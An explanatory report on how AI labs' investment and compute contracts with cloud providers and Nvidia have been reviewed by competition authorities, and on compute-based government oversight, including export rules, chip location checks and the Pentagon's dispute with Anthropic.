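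Competition is probably a stronger reason not to wait than the compute bills. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company even if other labs didn't, but would adopt the other "Pacing the Frontier" measures only if the whole industry did. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its AI development. A lab with no long-term contracts would face the same rivals, but it could cut its spending if it fell behind, while Anthropic would still owe most of its contracted payments.

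## How competition authorities have judged these ties

Competition authorities have examined suppliers' ties with AI labs since 2023. None has publicly blocked or undone an investment by Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia in Anthropic or OpenAI. In several cases the authority concluded that merger law didn't apply, so it did not decide whether the deal harmed competition.

### When a stake and a supply contract break the law

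Merger law applies when one company gains enough power over another. In the European Union, that generally means lasting control. The UK has a lower threshold, under which its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives a company "material influence", the ability to affect another company's commercial policy. The next level up is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes a spectrum with no "bright line" between the two.

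A company can have material influence over another without holding any votes in it. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) gives the example of a lender that could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the borrower changed its plans. A computing contract can give the supplier the same kind of influence over a lab if the lab depends on it heavily enough.

In the US, the Clayton Act prohibits buying even a non-controlling stake in a company if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, with an exception for purely passive investments. But buyers of non-voting shares, such as Google's and Amazon's in Anthropic, generally don't have to notify the authorities in advance. The authorities can still sue afterwards, though they have to find out about the deal and gather the evidence themselves.

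Other laws cover the contracts, regardless of who owns the shares. An exclusive supply agreement can be unlawful if it shuts rivals out of a large part of the market, and a dominant company can break the law by making customers buy one product to get another.

In both kinds of case, a common worry is foreclosure, which means cutting rivals off from something they need or from their customers. Authorities ask whether a company could do this, whether it would profit, and whether competition would suffer. For a cloud provider that owns a share *a* of one lab and considers refusing compute to another, refusal pays if:

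a × G > L

Here G is the extra profit the first lab makes from customers who leave its rival, and L is the profit the cloud provider loses by not selling the compute.

Suppose Google refused to sell $1 billion of compute to one of Anthropic's rivals, and the rival couldn't get it elsewhere and lost $2 billion of revenue. If a quarter of that revenue moved to Anthropic, which spends about 15 cents per dollar of revenue on serving customers, Anthropic would gain $425 million. Google's 13.4% share of that would be about $57 million. If Google normally earned $300 million on the compute, it would lose more than it gained by refusing.

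The answer changes if the customers move to Gemini instead, because Google keeps the whole $425 million. It also changes in a shortage, because Google can sell the same chips to someone else and so loses almost nothing by refusing. A cloud provider's own models may therefore give it a stronger reason to shut out rivals than its minority stakes do.

### The US study of three partnerships

The most detailed evidence on how the early partnerships worked comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares competition enforcement with the Justice Department. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Anthropic to hand over contracts and internal documents. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. FTC staff published the resulting report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and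 AI Developers*, in January 2025, based on documents the companies supplied up to September 2024.

According to public accounts, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. By November 2026, its minimum commitments to the two companies were about 33 times as large.

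The staff found that the cloud providers had obtained not only shares but also rights to part of the labs' revenue and, in some cases, the right to be consulted on important decisions. At least one lab in effect couldn't release a new model through its own service before its partner's cloud had it, or keep a better version for its own customers. One cloud provider had said publicly that its investment was separate from the lab's promise to buy cloud services, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. According to another document, the provider's risk was limited because it could resell the lab's capacity or use it itself.

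The labs also benefited from engineering help, access to the cloud providers' business customers, and discounts on computing that were sometimes much larger than those the providers advertised.

FTC staff identified three areas to watch:

- **Access to chips and engineers.** In 2023, one provider wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. This shows that small developers went short, but not that the provider was protecting its partner. Any supplier in a shortage would prefer customers who commit for years.
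- **Switching costs.** OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019. Changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.
- **Sensitive information.** One provider called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" into the computing that advanced AI would need. At least one had access to the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it.

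The information-sharing is the most worrying of these findings for a lab that competes with its suppliers. The finding does not show that Amazon or Google misused anything they learned from Anthropic, because the FTC removed the companies' names from most of the evidence and the labs had agreed to much of the sharing.

The FTC staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law. They said a full analysis would need evidence from companies outside the study, such as rival cloud providers and labs without a partner. The FTC has brought no public case over the three partnerships since then. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) describes the study's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain.

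### Three UK decisions

The CMA looked at the same three partnerships and declined to open a full merger review of any of them, each time for a different reason.

| Partnership | Date of decision | Did the cloud provider have material influence? | Why the CMA couldn't review it as a merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 27, 2024 | Not decided | Anthropic's UK revenue was too low, and the two companies' combined share of any UK market was too small |
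| Google and Anthropic | November 19, 2024 | No | Google had not gained enough power over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 5, 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | Microsoft's power had not grown into de facto control |

Under the rules at the time, the CMA could act on Amazon's partnership with Anthropic only if Anthropic had more than £70 million of UK revenue or the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) records that neither test was met.

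Anthropic also had to tell Amazon about any potential change of control so that Amazon could make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. A right like this can discourage other takeover bids, because bidders know that Amazon will get a chance to outbid them.

In Google's case, the CMA did examine influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seat, and other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. Anthropic bought most of its computing elsewhere and sold Claude through several channels. The companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact, but most of it was technical. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA relied particularly on the computing and distribution contracts being non-exclusive.

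Anthropic would probably now meet the UK revenue threshold that it missed in the Amazon case. The threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If only 1% of that came from the UK, its UK revenue would be roughly £250 million. A review of a new Amazon investment would therefore depend on whether it gave Amazon material influence over Anthropic. The reasoning in the Google case favours the companies on that question, because Anthropic has more suppliers and far more cash than it had in 2024.

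### How Microsoft's influence escaped review

The CMA's OpenAI decision gives critics their best evidence. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. OpenAI at first denied this, but later told the CMA about Microsoft's potential levers over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence", partly through its control of OpenAI's computing supply.

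In one example from early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. The CMA redacted much of the detail in its published decision, so it is unclear how far Microsoft was responsible for that outcome. At times OpenAI acted against Microsoft's interests, for instance by finding new investors and other sources of compute.

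The CMA had missed its chance to review Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. In 2019 it saw no reason to investigate, because OpenAI wasn't selling anything in the UK. When Microsoft told it about the $10 billion investment in early 2023, the CMA took the view that Microsoft had probably had material influence all along and that nothing had changed. By the time Sam Altman's dismissal and return prompted an investigation that December, it was too late to review the 2019 deal, so the CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft's influence had since risen to de facto control.

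The CMA judged Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's return. It also gave weight to the loosening of Microsoft's exclusivity in January 2025, six weeks before the decision. The investigation may have encouraged that change, although OpenAI's shortage of computing power is enough to explain it.

The formal stage of the inquiry lasted one day, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), after about 15 months of preliminary work. National Technology's *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* reported that critics of the outcome included Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove. The CMA stressed that it had not found the partnership free of competition concerns.

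Even when a partnership isn't a merger, an exclusive contract can break other laws. In October 2025, a group of ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in California, alleging that its exclusive deal with OpenAI had limited OpenAI's computing supply and raised the price of ChatGPT.

### The proposal to make Google sell its Anthropic shares

The most drastic US proposal came in a case in which Judge Amit Mehta ruled, in August 2024, that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search. That November, the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department was concerned that Google could use those stakes to control products that might one day replace its search engine.

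Anthropic objected, telling the court that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money and would help larger competitors such as OpenAI and Microsoft. The Justice Department dropped the demand in March 2025, saying it could have "unintended consequences" in a changing AI market. It asked instead that Google give notice before making further AI investments.

In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta let Google keep Chrome and its stake in Anthropic, but barred it from exclusive distribution contracts for several products, including the Gemini app. The ruling provides little evidence about whether Google's investment harmed competition between labs, because the case was about Google's monopoly in online search.

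### The Justice Department and Nvidia

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since the Biden administration. The inquiry covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The inquiry therefore covers Nvidia's investments in labs and neoclouds.

The most serious question is whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and its Groq processors. Officials are looking into this, according to a Reuters report cited by 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. In a shortage, a promise of extra GPUs could be worth more to a cloud provider than a discount. Such a condition could keep out rival makers of networking equipment and inference chips even if their products were better or cheaper. But Nvidia sells whole racks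 in which the chips and the network are designed to work together, so some customers would buy both without any pressure.

The Groq inquiry concerns how Nvidia structured a deal with Groq, a competitor that designed chips for running AI models. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired several of its executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross, in a deal reported at $20 billion. Because Nvidia didn't buy the company, it avoided the merger review that a purchase would have required. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, cites a *New York Times* report that the Justice Department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could seek fines but is unlikely to try to undo the deal.

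Nvidia called its deal with Groq an example of the American system promoting innovation. Its best legal argument is that the licence is non-exclusive and Groq still exists. A court would have to decide whether Groq could still compete without the people who left. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could review a similar arrangement as a merger, in which Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and licensed its technology. The authority cleared the deal because it didn't expect it to harm competition.

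Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face is an ordinary acquisition. Hugging Face runs the main site where developers share open AI models, with more than three million models and 18 million developers. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay Hugging Face's shareholders $11.9 billion and to set aside up to $1 billion to keep its employees, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026).

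Reuters reported on October 28 that U.S. Department of Justice officials were asking whether Nvidia's deal with Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point and let it hurt rivals. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) notes that CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not those specific questions. As of October 29, there was no report of a "second request", the demand for documents that begins an in-depth merger review.

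Hugging Face maintains tools that help developers run models on TPUs, Trainium and AMD's GPUs as well as on Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia let support for the other chips fall behind after buying Hugging Face, many smaller companies would find it harder to leave Nvidia. Frontier labs would be affected much less because they write their own software. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to other chip makers and cloud providers. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

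### Cases in Europe and Asia

European authorities reached much the same result as the CMA on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Germany's competition authority decided in 2023 that it couldn't review the investment because OpenAI had done too little business in Germany when Microsoft gained influence over it. In June 2024 the European Commission concluded that Microsoft hadn't acquired lasting control of OpenAI. The Commission kept asking about the exclusivity terms but has announced no case over them.

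France has gone further with Nvidia, searching its French offices in September 2023 in an investigation that was still open in October 2026. In a 2024 opinion on generative AI, the French competition authority expressed concern about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software and about Nvidia's investments in neoclouds such as CoreWeave. In December 2024, however, the European Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for sharing GPUs between tasks.

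China's case resembles the US inquiry into Nvidia's sales. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, China's regulator approved the deal on the condition that Nvidia not force customers to buy GPUs and networking equipment together. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law. The finding is weak evidence about what Nvidia did, because it came during trade talks and the White House said two months later that China had agreed to end its investigations of US chip companies. Japan and South Korea have published studies of competition in generative AI, but neither has announced a decision on the cloud providers' stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI.

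### How to tell help from harm

Critics argue that large companies have gained power over their most promising rivals through deals that merger law doesn't cover, and that start-ups without a wealthy partner struggle to get chips. The history of Microsoft and OpenAI supports the first claim quite well, but the evidence for the second mostly shows a general chip shortage.

Defenders reply that the suppliers' money created competitors. Amazon said its investment in Anthropic was "helping to spur entry and competition" (The Independent, *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*). CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, said the CMA had counted more than 300 competitors developing AI models. But very few of the 300 could afford to train a frontier model, so the count overstates competition at the frontier.

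A better argument for the partnerships is that they promote competition between chips. The FTC found that one cloud provider saw its partnership as a way to keep a major lab from training its models solely on a competitor's chips. Without a customer as large as Anthropic, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU might have remained much smaller rivals to Nvidia. Anthropic has also added suppliers since Google and Amazon invested in it, which makes it hard to argue that either company controls it.

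Several kinds of evidence would help settle the matter:

- **Records of who got chips during a shortage.** If a cloud provider turned away a competing lab and gave the chips to its partner for less money, that would support the critics. If it sold them to whoever paid most or committed longest, the partnership made little difference.
- **Prices and waiting times** for labs with and without a partner, for contracts of the same size and length. A large customer normally gets a discount, so a simple comparison of prices would mislead.
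- **Deliveries to Nvidia's customers.** The Justice Department could check whether companies that ordered AMD chips, or refused Nvidia's networking equipment, received fewer GPUs than similar companies that had ordered at the same time.
- **Plans that a lab dropped.** A supplier's power matters most if the lab gave up a profitable product or partner because the supplier objected.

In the ten months after Microsoft loosened its exclusivity, OpenAI announced very large deals with several other suppliers, which suggests that the exclusivity had been holding it back. But OpenAI's revenue and need for chips were also growing fast, so it would have bought much more computing power in 2025 anyway.

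### Proposed remedies

A forced sale of shares would be the simplest remedy to enforce, but it would leave the supply contracts in place. If Google sold its Anthropic stake, it would have less reason to favour Anthropic over other labs, but also less reason to treat it well, since Google would still own Gemini, a competing model. A sale makes more sense if the shares carry votes or the investor uses them to get information.

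Requiring advance notice of investments would be much less burdensome. The Justice Department sought such a requirement for Google in 2025, and the French authority has recommended more transparency about large technology companies' minority stakes. Notice would have helped with Microsoft and OpenAI only if the law had also let authorities review an investment in a small company with little revenue, or revisit the deal once the company had grown.

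An authority could also ban contract clauses that make supply exclusive or stop a lab from offering better models through its own service. It could require a cloud provider to keep a lab's plans and usage data from the provider's AI developers, though compliance would be hard to check.

The obvious remedy for Nvidia would be to forbid it from making GPU deliveries depend on other purchases. The authority would then have to decide how Nvidia should ration chips in a shortage, for example by order date or price. The rule could make rationing fairer but wouldn't increase the supply of chips. If the Hugging Face purchase goes ahead, the Justice Department could ask a court to make Nvidia's promise of openness binding.

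Governments have also tried to make it cheaper to change cloud providers. From January 2027, European law will ban fees for moving data to another provider, and a UK inquiry recommended in July 2025 that the CMA consider special rules for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. Lower fees would help ordinary companies more than frontier labs. At five cents a gigabyte, a typical list price for very large volumes, moving 100 petabytes costs $5 million, about what Anthropic spent on compute every hour in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's minimum commitments and the work of adapting its software are far greater obstacles to switching.

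## What the ties mean for government oversight of AI

Governments that want to oversee AI are also interested in the labs' dependence on suppliers. Few companies design the chips or run data centres large enough to train powerful models, so a government that can track the chips may be able to find out who is training such a model and, if necessary, stop them.

### The idea of governing AI through compute

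*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that compute is easier to govern than data or software. Datasets and trained models are easy to copy, but only one customer at a time can use a given chip. Officials can count chips and can find large data centres by the power they draw. Most of the supply also passes through a handful of companies. Governments could therefore use compute to see what labs are doing, to steer capacity towards uses they favour, and to enforce rules by cutting off access. Five of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI. The paper warned that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power.

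A month later, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed making cloud providers intermediaries between governments and labs. Providers would verify each customer's identity, work out what kind of job the customer was running, and add up the computing it used. Providers can often recognise training without reading the customer's code, because training keeps thousands of linked chips busy for weeks, while the load from serving users rises and falls during the day.

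Adding up the computing is harder than it sounds. The total for a training run is:

C = n × t × p × u

The number of calculations in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed the run achieves. A provider knows the first three from its bills. If a lab rents 20,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days, the run can't exceed about 1.6 × 10²⁶ calculations, and at 40% of peak speed it would perform 6.2 × 10²⁵. If the law sets a threshold of 10²⁶, the bill alone doesn't show whether the lab has crossed it.

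### What governments have adopted and dropped

The United States first aimed such measures at its own labs as well as at foreign customers, and has since concentrated on China.

| Measure | Who has to act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting of training runs above 10²⁶ calculations (October 2023) | Labs | President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025 |
| US identity checks on foreign cloud customers (proposed January 2024) | Cloud providers | The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule |
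| Customer checks in California's bill SB 1047 | Operators of large computing clusters | The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024 |
| EU notification of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Labs | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53, for models above 10²⁶ calculations | Labs | In force since January 2026, without SB 1047's customer checks |
| US licences for chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Chip exporters and data centres | In force since November 19, 2026 |
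| US chip location checks | Chip makers and exporters | In the House's defence bill in December 2026 |

The November 2026 rule is the closest the US has come to making cloud providers check their customers. Since 2009, the Commerce Department had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore legally rent them in a country such as Malaysia. The department's export-control bureau, BIS, presented the new rule as a way to stop such rentals (BIS, 2026).

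Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to carry out 10²⁶ calculations, so the rule covers customers much smaller than a frontier lab.

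*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres and exporters must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. But the rule gives the US government no new information about what Anthropic or OpenAI trains in American data centres.

### Checking where the chips are

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require chip makers to do more to stop smuggling. It gained support in March 2026 after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

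A July draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) allowed checks including on-site audits, certificates from American companies that run the chips themselves, and "ping-based" verification. In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore but is really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

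Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated location checks on H100s. A demonstration doesn't show how well the method works against smugglers, who might try to copy a chip's secret key to a device near the server. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a new way into the chips. This is a good argument against making the features compulsory, but a much weaker one against a law that also accepts audits. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, argues that without location checks the US has to choose between restricting exports broadly and tolerating smuggling.

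Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is. It would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting a chip in Singapore, so it can supplement customer checks but not replace them.

### Suppliers with a stake in the lab

Cloud providers have a conflict of interest when regulators rely on them to monitor a lab they partly own. Suppose Amazon reported an Anthropic training run and the regulator's response cut Anthropic's value by 5%. Amazon would lose about $8 billion on its $161 billion of shares. If the regulator discovered only one in ten unreported runs, the fine for not reporting would have to exceed $80 billion for reporting to be more profitable.

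Amazon might well report anyway, because its executives would not want to break the law and it needs governments' goodwill in many other areas. A supplier like Nscale would probably be less likely to report, because it might not survive losing Anthropic's business. Google's incentives are mixed, because it also competes with Anthropic and could learn a lot from any data it had to collect for a regulator.

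Banks face a similar conflict when they report suspicious transactions by profitable customers. But international banking rules generally cap a bank's exposure to a single client at 25% of its core capital, and no such cap applies to neoclouds. Governments could reduce the conflict by requiring billing systems to send reports automatically, so that no manager decides whether to report, and by having independent auditors check the reports.

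Some labs have no outside supplier that a government could ask for information. Google DeepMind trains on Google's own chips, and SpaceXAI runs its own data centres. Oversight through cloud providers would therefore work best for labs that rent computing power, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, unless the rules also required companies to report their internal use.

### A training run split between suppliers

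When a lab has six suppliers, each may see only part of its work. Suppose the law requires a cloud provider to report any customer that uses at least 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. A lab trains its model on text at cloud A with 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which takes about 19,000 H100s three months. It then copies the weights to cloud B for reinforcement learning and uses another 5 × 10²⁵, which takes about 16,000 H100s three months. Training used 1.1 × 10²⁶ calculations in total, but neither provider has to report the lab.

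The lab need not be hiding anything, since Anthropic already spreads its work across several suppliers' chips to save money.

A lab with n suppliers can use almost n times the reporting threshold T without any one supplier reaching it, so a lab with six could use close to 6 × 10²⁶. The government could lower the threshold to T/n. At least one supplier would then have to report any run that reached T, because n suppliers can't all provide less than 1/n of the total. But with six suppliers the threshold would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵, which would also cover many smaller models. Each report would still describe only part of a run, so somebody would have to match the reports and add them up.

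The new export rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as one system. Two separate clouds would probably not count as linked, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each and stay under the limit at both.

The EU avoids the problem by putting the reporting duty on the lab, which knows how much computation it used in total. Suppliers' records would still be useful for checking the lab's report. If a lab reported using 5 × 10²⁵ calculations for its largest model, but its suppliers had billed it for enough computing time to do 50 times as many, the regulator would have good reason to ask how the lab used the rest.

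Leased chips make it harder to decide who should keep those records. At Lake Mariner, for example, one company owns the TPUs, another owns the building, and a third, Fluidstack, operates the machines. Fluidstack is the obvious choice to keep the records, but a law written for cloud providers might not cover it. This gap will matter more if Anthropic leases a growing share of its chips.

### Nvidia, Anthropic and chip sales to China

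Labs and their suppliers also want different things from government. Nvidia has campaigned for years to sell more chips to China, while Anthropic has asked for tighter limits.

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called US export controls a failure. He argued that they had pushed China to develop its own chips faster, and that the US would gain more if Chinese developers kept building on American technology. Nvidia also has a lot of money at stake. Huang estimated that the Chinese market could soon be worth $50 billion a year.

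Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that export controls were the main obstacle to China getting the millions of chips it would need to match American labs. He also argued that a US lead would keep the most powerful systems out of the hands of an authoritarian government. This position also suits Anthropic's business, because the controls weaken its Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American customers.

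The dispute turned bitter in the spring of 2025, when Anthropic called for stronger enforcement and described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic that November, but this did not stop Anthropic's public criticism. Two months later, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

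Whether export controls work depends mainly on whether they hold back Chinese labs more than they help Chinese chip makers. Nvidia's argument that sales to China keep developers on its software is plausible over a decade or more. Its case for immediate sales is weaker during a shortage, because chips for China use memory and packaging that could go into chips for other customers. This competition for supply may explain why some cloud providers don't side with Nvidia. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon supported a bill to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones.

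The US government has loosened some export controls, while the Senate has moved to strengthen enforcement. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, and the government still allows such sales case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also suspended, until January 10, 2027, a rule extending restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). But in May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office.

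In December 2026, Congress was close to acting against Nvidia by restricting sales of its best chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. By December 8, the House's annual defence bill included the act, along with the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which would restrict exports of chip-making equipment. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days.

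Nvidia's political position had weakened by then. Johnson reports that the company had made $12 billion in chip deals with Megaspeed and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. Democrats on two congressional committees opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) reports that Huang returned as chief executive 11 days after resigning and faced questions in Congress about export controls.

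### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the US government came close to cutting Anthropic off from its suppliers in a dispute over contract terms that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded on February 24 that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused two days later.

On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it. He signed the designation on March 3, and on March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

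The ban on all business with Anthropic was far more dangerous to the company than the loss of its $200 million Pentagon contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and SpaceX launches its satellites. By November 2026, these four companies' contracts with Anthropic were worth up to $397 billion. If they had obeyed such a ban, Anthropic would have lost its largest sales channels and most of its computing power.

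In early March, Microsoft, Google and Amazon each read the designation narrowly, saying that customers could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Microsoft also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Huang had been more neutral just before the deadline, saying he hoped the two sides would reach a deal but that it wouldn't be the end of the world if they didn't.

The suppliers' later deals are better evidence than their statements. Google, Amazon and SpaceX signed large new deals with Anthropic between March and May. They had strong financial reasons to stand by Anthropic. The Pentagon's main cloud contract has a ceiling of $9 billion, shared among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon alone. But a government can punish a company in many ways besides withholding contracts, and the suppliers might have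 acted differently if the courts had backed the wider ban.

The courts have so far split over the case because Hegseth used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the ban on business with Anthropic in late March. In August she struck down one of the designations, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

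On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority gave weight to occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not to punish Anthropic for supporting AI regulation. Anthropic maintains that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

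The surviving designation covers the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It doesn't stop Amazon from renting chips to Anthropic, but it may discourage other labs from putting similar limits in their contracts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for leaving contractors unsure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

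Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

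### Public computing and national independence

Several governments have built AI supercomputers so that their researchers depend less on American cloud companies. The table shows roughly how long each supercomputer would take to train GPT-6 Astra, assuming every chip is as fast as an H100 and runs at 40% of its peak speed.

| Machine | Nvidia chips | Time to train GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | About 14 years |
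| Alps, Switzerland | About 10,800 | About 7 years |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | About 3 years |
| One planned EU "gigafactory" | About 100,000 chips, supplier open | About 9 months |

In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights that they trained on the Alps supercomputer. Training took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, about 1/150 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Public machines can therefore produce useful models, but the existing machines are far too small to compete with a frontier lab.

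The three existing machines free researchers from cloud providers, but they also run on Nvidia chips, which leaves governments dependent on an American chip designer and on US export policy. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource, a public programme, began in 2024 with computing donated partly by Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also supply the labs.

China has gone furthest towards replacing American suppliers, largely because export controls left it little choice. Huawei designs accelerators, and Chinese factories make them. Japan is subsidising Rapidus, a new foundry that plans to mass-produce two-nanometre chips from 2027. Europe has put public money into the processor designer SiPearl, but its first chip is a conventional processor and TSMC manufactures it.

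The November 2026 export rule may give other countries a reason to follow. Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need US licences for advanced AI chips, but qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, according to Morrison Foerster. Amazon could therefore find it easier than a Malaysian company to get chips for a data centre in Malaysia. In the short run, this will probably make these countries more dependent on American cloud providers.

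Publicly owned computers may be more useful for overseeing frontier labs than for competing with them. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, and a regulator with its own computers doesn't have to rent from a company that owns part of the lab. But the regulator would still need the lab's permission, or a legal right, to run the model on its own computers.
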